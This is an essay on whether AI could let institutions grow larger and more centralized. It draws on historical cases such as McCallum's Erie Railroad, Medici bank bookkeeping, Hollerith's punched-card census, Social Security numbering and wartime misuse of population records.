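# Risks from AI that lets institutions grow larger and more centralized

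## Why information limits the size of an organization

Institutional scale is the number of people, units or cases that one decision-making centre, such as a company's head office, a ministry or an army's general staff, can direct effectively. For most of history, such centres knew too little about distant subordinates to give them sensible orders, and could not quickly check whether they had followed them. Bookkeeping, the telegraph and the computer each loosened these limits somewhat. Artificial intelligence (AI) may loosen them much further, because it can read, compare and act on far more records than any staff of clerks could. The worry is power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions that many people or bodies used to share or check.

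### Enabling and replacing

AI can add to the power of a centre in two ways. A labour-replacing capability lets an organization do the same work with fewer people. A scale-enabling capability increases the number of people, units or cases under one centre even when the number of staff stays the same. In a firm, the people being directed are also employees, so "staff" here means only the managers, clerks and inspectors who direct them.

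A tax office with 500 inspectors might examine one return in fifty. If new software lets the same 500 inspectors examine every return, it has expanded what the office can do without replacing any inspectors. If the office instead dismisses 400 of them and still examines one return in fifty, the software has replaced labour. One AI system can easily do both, and how much of each depends on what the people in charge want from it.

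Most writing on AI and power starts from the idea that AI will replace human workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a selfish reason to look after them. If AI does the work and the revenue comes from AI profits, that reason weakens, and any firm or state that still relies on humans is at a competitive disadvantage. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, adds that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs an undertaking of that size has to persuade many people that it is at least tolerable, but a leader with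 an AI workforce would not. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar break in the mutual dependence of capital and labour, though as a tail risk. The 80,000 Hours profile also lists forces that work against concentration, such as commercial competition that makes good models widely available.

This argument holds even if no centre directs more people than before. At the extreme, the centre directs machines and hardly any people. If AI instead lets institutions grow larger, people remain at work and necessary, but more of them answer to the same centre. People can therefore keep at least some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, while making decisions in fewer separate places.

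### What stops organizations growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well, and why one giant firm does not do everything if firms have advantages. His answer was what economists now call transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing on a price and holding the other side to the bargain. Williamson (1988) restates the idea in *The Logic of Economic Organization*: a firm has a role where it can organize transactions internally for less than they would cost on the market. It stops growing when one more transaction costs as much inside as outside. Cheaper information can therefore make firms larger or smaller, because it makes a large firm easier to run but also makes outside suppliers easier to find and compare. Coase had already noticed this with the telephone and the telegraph.

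Herbert Simon's work on administration, from the 1940s onward, helps explain why internal costs rise. Even people who try to decide sensibly can attend to only a few things at a time, know few of the alternatives, and foresee few of the consequences. Simon called this bounded rationality. It limits a centre's processing capacity, which is the number of units the centre can consider in one round of decisions. Beyond that number, the centre needs intermediaries, who each handle a part and report on it.

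Managers at each layer of a hierarchy condense the information from below and interpret the orders from above, so some of the content is lost or changed. This distortion is called control loss. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used it to explain what limits a firm's size. In his model, each manager has *s* subordinates, and a fraction α of each subordinate's effort serves the manager's aims. Each added layer multiplies the workforce by *s* but useful output by only α*s*, so output per worker falls to a fraction α of what it was. Eventually, another layer would cost more in wages than it would bring in.

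How much control loss limits an organization's size is open to dispute. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that the limit depends on how supervision works. Control loss may cap a firm's size if employees know when a supervisor is watching, but the height of the hierarchy sets no cap if they cannot tell. This matters for AI because software can check a person's work at unpredictable moments far more cheaply than a supervisor can. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn modeled hierarchies in which the quality of communication between layers changes over time. They concluded that every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even in a perfectly stable environment. They call this a conjecture and support it with a simulation, so it is not an established finding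 about actual firms.

A centre also has to collect the information. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how little early states knew about the people they ruled, who measured land in local units, held it by local custom and often had no fixed surname. Officials responded by introducing permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. These increased what Scott calls legibility, the degree to which people and activities appear in records that a distant authority can use. Such records omit a lot, including tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot easily state. Scott traced several disastrous state schemes, including Soviet collectivization, to planners who trusted the records and ignored tacit knowledge. Friedrich Hayek had earlier made a related argument about local knowledge against central planning. Codification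 turns tacit knowledge into records or models that a centre can move and copy, but it extends the centre's reach only as far as the codified version is good enough to act on.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a firm has 100,000 workers, each manager directs 8 subordinates (a span of control of 8), and each layer passes on 90% of the information that matters. The workers need 12,500 managers, who in turn need 1,563 managers above them. The next layers up have 196, 25 and 4 people, with one chief at the top.

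| Span of control | Layers of managers | Managers | Share that survives the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | about 14,300 | about 53% |
| 30 | 4 | about 3,450 | about 66% |

The 90% is an assumption, and using it for every span probably makes wide spans look better than they are. A manager with 30 subordinates has less time for each and will probably miss more. If the rate per layer drops from 90% to about 85%, four layers deliver no more than six did at 90%, and the firm gains no control. Information technology may let the span widen without that drop. The payments company Block makes a similar claim about AI.

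If a technology raised this firm's span from 8 to 30, the firm could keep its 100,000 workers and dismiss about 10,800 managers. It could instead keep all 14,300 managers and expand to about 415,000 workers, perhaps by buying competitors, still with four layers of management. Only the second choice uses the technology to make the firm larger, and job statistics would barely reveal it.

### The New York and Erie Railroad

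Daniel McCallum ran into these limits in 1854, when he took charge of operations on the New York and Erie Railroad. The line had nearly 500 miles of track and, according to *Managing Big Business*, four thousand employees. No American business had much experience running anything that large. The largest steamboat line on the western rivers had six boats and rarely would have cost more than $175,000 a year to run (Chandler 1965, *The Railroads*). The Erie spent about $2,680,000, according to *Handbook of Railroad Construction* (Vose 1857), an engineering manual that reprints part of McCallum's report to the stockholders.

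Long railroads at the time cost more per mile to operate than short ones, contrary to what economies of scale would suggest. McCallum thought this was because a superintendent couldn't manage a long road in person. The superintendent of a fifty-mile road could be out on the line most of the time, knew every man personally and settled questions as they came up, so even a poor system might be adequate. Nobody could work that way on five hundred miles, so a long road without a strict system lost money.

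McCallum's system for managing the New York and Erie Railroad consisted largely of paperwork. An 1855 chart by McCallum and Henshaw, *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization*, shows the company as a branching tree, with the number and class of employees in each department. Rosenthal (2013), in *Big data in the age of the telegraph*, describes the hourly, daily and monthly reports from which McCallum calculated figures such as cost per ton-mile and average load per car. His principles, which Vose reprints, include a proper division of responsibilities, enough authority to carry them out, and a system of reports that would reveal errors immediately and "point out the delinquent". Each subordinate took orders only from an immediate superior.

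The telegraph took away much of the discretion of train conductors on the Erie Railroad. Discretion is the freedom of a local manager or official to depart from a rule or the centre's instructions when deciding a case. The Erie ran trains in both directions on a single track. Without a telegraph, the train that reached a passing place first waited a few minutes and then crept forward, its crew expecting to meet the other train somewhere ahead. When the trains met, one had to back up. With a telegraph, an order fixed the passing place, and both crews had to wire back their understanding of it before either train could move.

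It is less clear who gained the discretion that conductors lost. Vose, who admired the system, wrote that the general superintendent, in a New York office, could tell at any moment where each car or engine was to within one mile, and could "in reality control the whole road". Rosenthal reads the same system as a case of delegation. McCallum left daily scheduling to the superintendents of the five divisions, who were closer to the action and had the best data, and sent the board only what it could use. The two accounts are compatible. Discretion moved up from the conductor to the division, and headquarters could leave it there because it would soon learn from the reports if a superintendent was bad.

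All this took more managers. History Matters' *Marshall Kirkman Dissects the Science of Railroads* records that railroads were the first American businesses with a large number of salaried managers. The Erie therefore does not fully meet the test of constant staff, since its system needed superintendents, clerks and telegraph operators. It does show that a technology of control can enlarge an organization and its payroll together.

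Good information did not ensure obedience either. McCallum could locate every engine on the railroad, but he still depended on engineers to run them. According to *Making of the New York and Erie Railroad organizational diagram* (Rougeux, 2025), a designer's history of the chart, McCallum's insistence on his rules led to resentment, money troubles and the first strike of railroad engineers in America, and he resigned in 1857.

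### Direct rule

Rulers of large territories face a similar choice between governing through local powers and sending their own officials. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths model it as a bargain between an imperial centre and a weaker polity. The centre can accept tribute, which is cheap to arrange but partly withheld by local rulers, or collect directly, which is reliable but requires roads, garrisons and offices. Let *D* be what the territory can yield, *t* the share the centre can demand, *m* the fraction of tribute it can expect to receive, and *d* the fixed cost of direct rule. Tribute brings in *mtD* and direct rule brings in *tD* − *d*, so the centre prefers direct rule when *d* is smaller than (1 − *m*)*tD*. Better transport and communication favour centralization by lowering *d*, and a richer territory favours it by raising *D*. In the model, the threat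 of war, which many historians credit with building the modern state, does not change the centre's preference. It can make a weaker polity more willing to accept direct rule, but only where the centre already wants it.

Butcher and Griffiths compare two states of the late eighteenth century. The Oyo Empire in West Africa had no wheeled transport, and its king relied on tribute that towns brought to an annual festival; the large town of Saki owed two rams and ten bags of cowries. Perhaps one royal agent lived in each town to monitor it. Mysore, in southern India, had roads, ox carts and a money economy, and its ruler Tipu Sultan replaced many of the local tax farmers with officials who answered to the capital. By the end of his reign this civil bureaucracy took up as much as a quarter of revenue, so here too central control meant a bigger staff. The comparison does little more than make the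 model plausible, since Mysore and Oyo differed in many ways at once.

Butcher and Griffiths point out a complication in their model. If better communication lets the centre see what local rulers collect, *m* rises and tribute becomes the better option. Better communication may then leave local powers in place under closer watch, so an organization chart alone will not show how far control has moved. McCallum similarly left his division superintendents in charge of the timetable.

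### When scale becomes a risk

Large centralized systems do a lot of good. Telegraph orders made head-on collisions less likely on the Erie Railroad, and Tipu Sultan's regulations forbade his revenue officers from forcing villagers to make up a shortfall. A national pension office can pay people in poor districts on the same terms as people in rich ones, and a health ministry that sees every district's figures can send vaccines where an outbreak has started. Small, local institutions can be ignorant, corrupt or cruel, and sometimes people can appeal against them only to a distant central authority.

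An organization's size becomes a risk when it outgrows people's means of checking the organization, contesting its decisions or leaving it. Those means do not grow automatically. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, claimants contest one in a hundred, and a tribunal can hear 1,000 appeals. Software then lets the same staff decide two million cases. If claimants appeal at the same rate, there are 20,000 appeals and 19,000 of them go unheard, even if the agency is as accurate and well-intentioned as before. Growth can also remove the option to leave. A shipper who disliked the Erie's rates might look for another carrier, and an engineer could quit for another railroad, but a claimant has nowhere else to take a claim when one office handles all of them.

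A central authority's reach can also outlast the people who built it. The British East India Company defeated and killed Tipu Sultan in 1799 but largely kept the revenue institutions he had set up.

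## Double-entry bookkeeping and firms with distant branches

More than five centuries before McCallum took over the Erie, Tuscan merchants were running offices too far away to supervise in person. A letter from Florence to Bruges took weeks, so the manager in Bruges had to buy, sell and lend without waiting for a reply. The owners could only check his decisions afterwards, by reading the accounts. By about 1300, Italian merchants had developed double-entry bookkeeping, a method that made accounts much easier to check and that modern accounting software still uses.

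### How the method works

In double-entry bookkeeping, a business keeps a separate account for cash, for each kind of goods and for each person or firm it deals with. It records every transaction in the ledger twice, as a debit in the account that receives something and as a credit in the account that gives it. The two amounts are equal, so total debits must equal total credits.

Suppose a Florentine bank opens a branch in Bruges, and the branch makes four transactions in its first year.

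1. Florence sends 1,000 florins. The branch debits cash and credits Florence, to which it now owes the money.
2. The branch buys wool for 600 florins. It debits wool and credits cash.
3. It sells all the wool for 750 florins. It debits cash 750, credits wool 600, and credits the other 150 to profit, which it owes to its owners.
4. It lends 500 florins to a cloth merchant. It debits the merchant's account and credits cash.

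At the end of the year the manager works out what remains in each account and lists the results in a trial balance.

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 650 | |
| Cloth merchant | 500 | |
| Florence | | 1,000 |
| Profit | | 150 |
| Total | 1,150 | 1,150 |

The manager sends a copy to Florence, where the bank's ledger has an account for Bruges with a debit of 1,000 florins. If the manager had recorded receiving only 900, the branch's books could still balance, but they would not match the ledger in Florence.

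Now suppose a clerk enters the loan correctly under cash but writes 50 instead of 500 in the merchant's account. The debits come to 700 and the credits to 1,150, so the clerk knows there is a mistake and can look for one that would leave a gap of 450.

Fraud can be much harder to find. If the manager pockets 200 florins and records a loan of 200 to a merchant who does not exist, cash falls by 200, loans rise by 200 and both columns still total 1,150. Florence would have to send someone to Bruges to look for the merchant. The books can also be wrong without any theft. If the real cloth merchant goes bankrupt, the branch has lost 350 florins instead of gaining 150, but the totals still agree as long as the manager keeps recording the debt at 500.

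### From Tuscan ledgers to a printed manual

The Florentine firm Giovanni Farolfi and Company kept one of the oldest surviving double-entry ledgers at its branch in Salon, Provence, in 1299 and 1300. Historians do not know who invented the method, or whether it began in Tuscany or Genoa.

Florentine firms widely adopted double-entry bookkeeping only after 1380. Padgett's *Transposition and Refunctionality*, an abridgement of a 2006 study with Paul McLean, reports a survey of surviving company ledgers. None of the 20 companies from before 1378 put a client's debits and credits on facing pages, where an owner could compare them at a glance. All five companies from 1382 to 1399 did, as did about 90% of the 14 from the next three decades. The samples are small, and this layout is not the same as double entry, though the two spread through Florence together.

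Double-entry bookkeeping spread along with a new kind of firm. Earlier Florentine companies were often single partnerships in which many relatives shared control. From 1383, several bankers and merchants instead set up a separate partnership for each branch, with its own manager and books, and linked the partnerships by being the dominant owner of each. Padgett points out that this structure, though formally decentralized, centralized control in practice, because one or a few owners replaced a committee of many.

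The best evidence that double-entry bookkeeping served firms with distant branches comes from the merchant Francesco Datini. He adopted double entry and the facing-page layout at a new branch in Pisa in 1383, and used the layout in Florence, Genoa and Barcelona as each branch opened. His older company in Avignon did not switch to the layout until 1398. If Datini had simply thought the layout better for any business, he would have had little reason to leave Avignon out for 15 years.

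Padgett traces the new firms themselves to politics. In 1378 wool workers briefly seized the government of Florence in the Ciompi revolt. The elite that regained power drew the city's domestic bankers into public office and overseas trade, and the bankers brought their contracts and accounting habits with them. In this account, the firms' new structure created a need for better bookkeeping, which then made the firms easier to run.

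In 1494 the friar and mathematician Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double entry, in a mathematical textbook. Merchants already used the method, but *A Modern Look At The Banco De' Medici* (Fazzini, Fici et al., 2016) credits Pacioli's book with spreading it through Italy and then to France, Germany and the Low Countries. The Medici bank, the most famous bank to have used double entry, also collapsed in 1494.

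### The Medici bank

Giovanni di Bicci de' Medici founded the Medici bank in Florence in 1397. It employed 17 people in the early 1400s, but by 1452 it had branches in Rome, Venice, Pisa, Milan, Geneva, Avignon, Bruges and London. Each branch was a partnership that had its own capital and ledgers and treated the other branches as customers. The Medici usually held most of the capital (72% in Bruges in 1451), and the contracts gave majority partners the right to control the business.

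Branch managers were partners too, and their contracts gave them a larger share of the profit than their share of the capital. When the Lyon branch opened in 1466, the Medici supplied 66% of the capital but took 40% of the profit. This gave managers a reason to work hard where nobody could watch them.

The books helped the owners judge the results. Once a year each manager closed the accounts and sent a balance sheet and a statement of profit and loss to Florence. The bank's directors were supposed to go through the balances entry by entry and pick out debtors who were late or insolvent. Head office sent instructions by letter between balances, and managers travelled to Florence every two or three years to report in person. Dissatisfied owners could decline to renew a partnership or end it with six months' notice.

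The accounts did not always balance. In a 1427 balance for the Florence office, assets exceeded liabilities and capital by about 2,550 florins out of 100,000, which Fazzini and colleagues attribute to careless double entry. The Lyon branch's 1467 balance was only about 60 scudi out, on a total of 108,050. The bookkeeper noted next to each debt when payment was likely, writing in one case only that the debtor "will pay sooner or later". Nobles and senior clergy owed the branch 18,580 scudi, about one and a half times its capital of 12,400. The reserve for bad debts and unpaid wages was 719 scudi.

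Loans to rulers did the worst damage. The first partnership contract for the Bruges branch had banned them. A later one allowed the manager, Tommaso Portinari, to lend the Duke of Burgundy, Charles the Bold, up to 6,000 pounds groat, the money of Flanders. *Relations with Florence and The Activities of Tommaso Portinari* describes how Portinari also served the duke as a councillor. Lorenzo de' Medici, who then owned the bank, reckoned that Charles ended up owing 16,150 pounds, more than five times the branch's capital in 1451. Bruges had also taken over bad debts from the London branch, which had lent heavily to King Edward IV, partly because it needed royal permission to export wool.

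When Lorenzo closed the Bruges branch, its losses came to more than 70,000 florins, about as much as the capital the Medici had in all their branches and workshops in 1452. Portinari had insisted that the doubtful assets on the books were worth their stated value, so Lorenzo's agent made him accept them at that value in the settlement. In Lyon, the manager Lionetto de' Rossi had understated the branch's bad debts and borrowed from other banks, which made its profits look healthy. Double entry could not correct this kind of control loss, because the books could balance however badly the manager valued the loans.

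The owners did, however, have warnings about Bruges and London. Angelo Tani, a former partner in Bruges who had spent two years repairing the London branch, asked Lorenzo to restrict its lending. Lorenzo replied that he did not understand such matters. He left most of the business to Francesco Sassetti, the general manager, and the bank seldom inspected its branches. Raymond de Roover, who wrote the standard history of the bank, thought the trouble began earlier, when Lorenzo's grandfather Cosimo spent on politics the time he needed for choosing managers and watching for fraud. Better accounts had not greatly increased how much information the owners could process, since somebody still had to read the accounts, understand them and act.

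The branch managers were only one cause of the Medici bank's downfall, although *Francesco Sassetti and the Downfall of the Medici Banking House* (1943) notes that Machiavelli and Adam Smith both blamed them. English wool also became scarcer, changes in the value of gold and silver hurt the bank, and the Medici lost power in Florence in 1494. Historians still disagree about how much Portinari lent the duke and how unwise the lending was.

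### Colbert and Louis XIV

Jean-Baptiste Colbert, finance minister to Louis XIV of France, tried to give the king the kind of overview that a merchant got from a ledger. He sent officials into the countryside to count cows and assess armaments, and commissioned miniature account books for the king's coat pocket. Soll writes in *Louis XIV's accounting shenanigans and the threat they pose today* that from 1661 Louis received new books twice a year, showing his spending, revenues and assets.

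The French state did not keep full double-entry books, however. Hoskin and Macve, in *L'Etat c'est moi*, distinguish the basic technique of checking paired entries against each other from a closed system that also tracks income, expenses and capital. Colbert used only the basic technique, mainly to audit tax revenues and correct officials who misbehaved. He also severely restricted outsiders' access to state documents, so these accounts helped the king control his officials but gave the public no power over him.

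After Colbert died in 1683, Louis XIV, whose wars and palaces kept him in deficit, stopped the pocket accounts Colbert had given him. According to the historian Jacob Soll, Louis had come to see them as a record of his own failures. He also broke up the central administration, so no later minister could combine the ministries' accounts and judge how the king was managing.

The government tried again in 1716, when four financiers, the Paris brothers, persuaded it to use double entry to supervise tax collectors. The Treasury hoped to receive its money sooner and pay less interest. The system gradually spread to other parts of the royal finances but ended in 1726, partly because the financiers it would have supervised opposed it. Louis and the financiers who opposed the system had the power to get rid of accounts they disliked, while a branch manager in Lyon did not. Errors in arithmetic did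 not cause either failure.

### Did double entry make capitalism possible?

The German economic historian Werner Sombart thought that capitalism depended on double entry. *The Dutch East-India Company and accounting for social capital* (Robertson and Funnell, 2012) explains the reasoning. Capitalists continually reinvest their profits, and to do that rationally they must be able to measure the return on each investment. In the Bruges example, the books show a profit of 150 on capital of 1,000, a return of 15%, which a simple list of debts would not show.

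Ryan's *Did double-entry bookkeeping contribute to economic development, specifically the introduction of capitalism?* reviews a series of articles in which the economist Basil Yamey attacked this view from the 1940s onward. He argued that most merchants knew their own dealings so well that they hardly needed a profit figure. They calculated profit irregularly, if at all, and rarely used it to make decisions. By 1964 Yamey saw no apparent advantage in double entry over simpler bookkeeping and thought it had become standard because accounting courses taught it. *The evolution of double entry bookkeeping* explores another possibility, that the method helped firms survive even though nobody has fully explained how.

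Yamey's argument is strongest for merchants who ran their own businesses. It is weaker for a firm with distant branches, because the owner has not seen the deals and may have little besides the accounts to judge a manager by. The Medici, for example, used yearly accounts to decide whether to keep a manager on.

The Dutch East India Company is hard to reconcile with Sombart's argument. Its charter of 1602 gave it a monopoly on Dutch shipping east of the Cape of Good Hope, and it survived until 1799, employing tens of thousands of people at its height. Yet its investors did not have the information to calculate their returns. According to Robertson and Funnell, they neither expected nor asked for it, so double entry of Sombart's kind was not necessary for Dutch capitalism. The company used its accounts to hold senior managers responsible for the money and goods in their care. Its history is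 good evidence that a huge company could raise capital without showing investors the return on it, but much weaker evidence that the company could have controlled its staff without careful records.

Although the company was large, its directors in the Netherlands had to leave many decisions to the governor-general in Batavia (now Jakarta). They could wait well over a year for an answer to a question sent there, and better bookkeeping would not have shortened the voyage.

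The timing also counts against double entry having played a large causal role. The Bardi and Peruzzi companies of Florence, which failed in the 1340s, were larger than the Medici bank ever became, and they grew before the facing-page ledger reached the city. Large firms with foreign branches were therefore possible without double entry. Padgett's evidence suggests that it spread in Florence because a new kind of firm had a use for it.

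Double-entry bookkeeping itself probably had a narrower effect, which was to make absentee ownership easier. Before the Ciompi revolt, upper-class Florentine bankers usually ran their own businesses and took on less experienced junior partners. Afterwards they more often financed partners with more banking experience than they had, and supervised them partly through the books. An owner could now control several businesses without running any of them, and the same arrangement allowed Lorenzo de' Medici to own a bank he did not understand.

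## Punched cards and the administration of whole populations

Lorenzo de' Medici struggled to follow the accounts of a handful of bank branches. A government recording every person in its territory had millions of entries, which clerks counted by hand until the late nineteenth century. Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the 1880 US census, then invented a way to count them electrically using punched cards. Governments first used the cards to describe populations, and from the 1930s to keep a running account for each person.

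### One card per person

Each of Hollerith's census cards stood for one person, and each position on the card stood for one fact, such as being female or being an immigrant. A clerk read the census form and punched a hole for every fact that applied. According to the Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, a clerk could prepare about 500 cards a day.

Counting went much faster. A second clerk put the card in a press that closed like a waffle iron and pushed a set of spring-loaded pins against it. Wherever the card had a hole, a pin passed through it into a small well of mercury and completed an electrical circuit, which moved a dial forward by one. The machine had 40 dials, so it could count many facts in one pass. The clerk then dropped the card into a drawer of the sorting table beside the machine. An experienced clerk could get through 80 cards a minute.

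The cards were most useful for questions that combine several facts, which statisticians call cross-tabulations. Take six people:

| Card | Sex | Immigrant | Works in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | Yes | Mill |
| 2 | Female | No | Mill |
| 3 | Male | Yes | Mill |
| 4 | Male | No | Farm |
| 5 | Female | No | Farm |
| 6 | Male | Yes | Farm |

Suppose a group includes three women, three immigrants and three mill workers, and only one person is all three. The totals alone can't show this, because they would fit any number of immigrant women in the mill from zero to three. A clerk with a punched card for each person can find the number by sorting the cards by workplace, sorting the mill workers' cards by sex, and counting the immigrants among the women.

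Without punched cards, a clerk needs a tally sheet with a box for every combination of facts. Three yes-or-no facts need only eight boxes, but 2 sexes, 10 age groups, 5 birthplaces and 20 occupations need 2 × 10 × 5 × 20 = 2,000, and the clerk has to find the right box for each person in the country. If an official later asks about marital status as well, the clerk has to recount the forms, whereas the cards can go through the machine again.

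The machines had little advantage for simple counts. Gruenberger's *Computing Manual* (1952) still advised that paper and pencil were quicker and cheaper for totalling the answers to each question separately, and that IBM equipment was worth using on questionnaires only for complex cross-tabulations.

Hollerith's results in an 1888 trial fit that advice. The census authorities asked three contestants to process the 1880 returns from four areas of St Louis. Hollerith took 72.5 hours to punch the data onto cards, while his rivals took 100.5 and 144.5 hours to record it. He then needed only 5.5 hours to prepare it for tabulation, against 44.5 and 55.5 hours for the others. Punching took up 93% of his time, but it only had to be done once, however many tables were wanted later.

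### The censuses of 1880 and 1890

Hollerith won the contract for the 1890 census. Except for the processing times, the 1880 figures below come from the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census Historical Facts* and the 1890 figures come from its *Facts by Decade*.

| | 1880 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50,189,209 | 62,979,766 |
| Enumerators | 31,382 | 46,408 |
| Total cost | $5,791,000 | $11,547,000 |
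| Cost per person | 11.5 cents | 18.3 cents |
| Pages of published reports | 21,458 | 26,408 |
| Processing | Most of the decade | General count nearly complete by August 1891 |

Between 1880 and 1890, the US population grew by a quarter and the cost of the census doubled. Part of the increase went on fieldwork, since the number of enumerators rose by almost half. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) reports that the cost of processing fell by $5 million. This is probably a saving compared with counting the 1890 returns by hand, not a fall from 1880, when the whole census cost only $5.8 million, including enumerators' pay.

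Nobody knows exactly how much time the machines saved. WETA found estimates ranging from a month and a half to three years. According to Smithsonian Magazine, experts of the day forecast that tabulating the 1890 census without the machines would take 13 years, but nobody could test that forecast.

The evidence that the machines increased output is clearer. After the 1880 census, officials dropped many of the cross-tabulations they had planned. By December 1891 the census office had published ten times as much information as at the same point a decade earlier. It used the machines to find out more about the country and did not spend less as a result.

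This did not yet make institutions much larger. A government can learn a lot about its people from a table of occupations, but an official cannot use the table to pay, tax or summon a particular person.

### Social Security opens 38 million accounts

The Social Security Act of 1935 promised American workers an old-age pension based on their total wages in the jobs the Act covered. The government therefore had to add up each worker's pay over decades, often from many employers. According to the Social Security Administration's *Research Note #6*, a French industrial expert the government hired as an adviser concluded that this was impossible and that it should abandon the idea.

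Names alone could not distinguish the accounts. Cronin (1985), in *Fifty Years of Operations in the Social Security Administration*, reports that planners found 33 men named John Smith in a Washington phone book. The Social Security Board settled on a nine-digit number. It considered stamping the number on a small metal plate, but newspapers ran pictures of discs on chains for workers to wear, and many people objected to "dog tags". The Board also rejected fingerprints, which the public associated with criminals.

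Post offices began registering workers in November 1936 and received nearly 26 million applications in about four months. Corson (1938), who was then running the bureau in charge, reported in *Administering Old-Age Insurance* that the total had passed 38 million by the end of March 1938. Some people had applied more than once, but no more than 3 or 4% of applicants had duplicate numbers.

The Board had a choice between manual bookkeeping, which two office-machine companies proposed, and punched cards from IBM, the company that had grown out of Hollerith's. The costs were about the same. The Board chose IBM because it thought a mechanized system would adapt better to new procedures and more work. Fay and Wasserman (1938), in *Accounting Operations of the Bureau of Old-Age Insurance*, explain how the system worked:

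1. Clerks punched a master card for each worker, with the account number, name, date of birth, sex and color.
2. When an employer reported its wages, clerks punched an earnings card for each employee. Machines checked that the cards added up to the employer's total.
3. Machines sorted the earnings cards into order of account number.
4. A new machine, the collator, compared each earnings card with the master card for the same number. If the names disagreed, clerks took the account out and searched the files.
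5. An accounting machine read the amount from the card and printed it on the worker's ledger sheet.

The collator could compare and merge between 240 and 480 cards a minute, according to IBM's *The birth of Social Security*. Hollerith's census machine had added up cards without regard to whose they were, but the collator could match cards about the same person from different files. This made it possible to keep an individual account for every worker in a country, at a cost of less than 25 cents per account a year.

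The system worked less smoothly than its managers suggested in public. Fay and Wasserman estimated in June 1938 that fewer than one wage card in 5,000 would require a letter to an employer. Yet according to a later article from the Social Security Administration, 7.4 million wage items for 1937, a tenth of the total, reached Baltimore without enough information to identify the worker. The share for 1938 was just under 4%. Clerks had to trace these items because an unidentified wage could reduce the worker's pension.

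To do this work, the bureau grew from 164 employees in September 1936 to more than 7,500 in March 1938, including claims officers and local office staff. About 2,500 people had come to the records office in Baltimore to process the first registrations, according to the Social Security Administration's *Operations in the Candler Building 1936-1960*. With 38 million applications, the bureau had roughly one employee for every 5,000 registered workers. Over the next 20 years, the accounting staff grew by 35% while its workload more than doubled. Computers helped the staff in the last few of those years.

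The machines put few government clerks out of work here, because nobody had done this job before. They made the program practical, and running it then required hiring thousands of people. This also happened on the Erie Railroad, where a technology that extended the centre's reach added to its payroll. Clerical workers grew from about 3% of the American workforce in 1900 to nearly 10% in 1940, although typewriters, telephones and larger companies also contributed a lot to that growth.

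The number also gained new uses. It was originally only for recording wages, and Corson had promised that workers' personal information would remain confidential. The tax authorities adopted it for taxpayers in 1962 and the Defense Department for military personnel in 1967, and in 1976 the states gained permission to use it for various official purposes. A number that many agencies share makes it much easier to merge their files, which the US government is now doing.

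### Finding people without their names

Governments could use population records against people long before the punched card. In 1884, officials took a census of the San Carlos reservation in Arizona and gave Apache men brass tags, with a shape for each tribe, a letter for each band and a number for each man. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, quote a memoir by an American who saw the system in use. An officer looking for deer poachers walked down a line of men and picked out the culprits by their tags alone.

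Seltzer and Anderson distinguish population records by how precisely they locate someone. A list of names and addresses is ideal for a soldier looking for members of a minority, while a national total is of little use. The soldier can also use a count for a single village or city block to decide where to look, even though it doesn't include names.

The US Census Bureau supplied counts like these during the Second World War. It published its first special figures on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for small districts of West Coast cities, and it later provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. It also sent Calvert Dedrick, a senior statistician, to San Francisco to help with the evacuation. The army forced about 120,000 people out of their homes and into camps. Kenneth Prewitt, who later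 headed the bureau, told LAist that the figures identified no individual but showed which blocks to go to.

The law had seemed to rule this out. The census act of 1929 prohibited using a person's answers to their detriment, and the bureau had refused several requests from the FBI. Anderson and Seltzer trace in *Discussion* how this protection ended. In 1939 the Justice Department drafted a bill to open individual records to the FBI and military intelligence, but the census director, William Austin, opposed it and the government dropped it. Austin had to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over, his successor, J. C. Capt, was working to change the law. Capt's bill stalled in the House of Representatives, and his request for a presidential order failed. In February 1942 he got an amendment added to the Second War Powers Act, which passed in March.

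The bureau later used its new freedom to release names. In August 1943, while investigating threats against President Roosevelt, the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, and the bureau identified 79 people within seven days (Los Angeles Times, 2007). The release was legal because the bureau, which was responsible for protecting the records, had lobbied to remove the protection. Anderson and Seltzer found the evidence of this release more than 60 years later. According to HeraldNet, the records contain no evidence that names were released elsewhere in the country, though the speed of the answer made Seltzer suspect that the bureau had done this before.

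### The Netherlands, Belgium and France

Dutch officials completed a national population register shortly before the German invasion in 1940. Municipal officials kept an up-to-date card on each person that included their religion. The director of the statistical office wrote in 1938 that the system would follow everyone "from cradle to grave", which he thought would simplify administration and help social research. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, had adapted it into special registers of Jews and Gypsies. He also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

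In the Netherlands 73% of Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the register played a critical role in the high Dutch toll. Jewish refugees from Germany and other countries had a lower death rate in the Netherlands than Dutch Jews did, and they think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. People at the time also thought the records mattered. The Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry in March 1943, and in April 1944 British aircraft bombed a building in The Hague that held duplicate records of identity cards.

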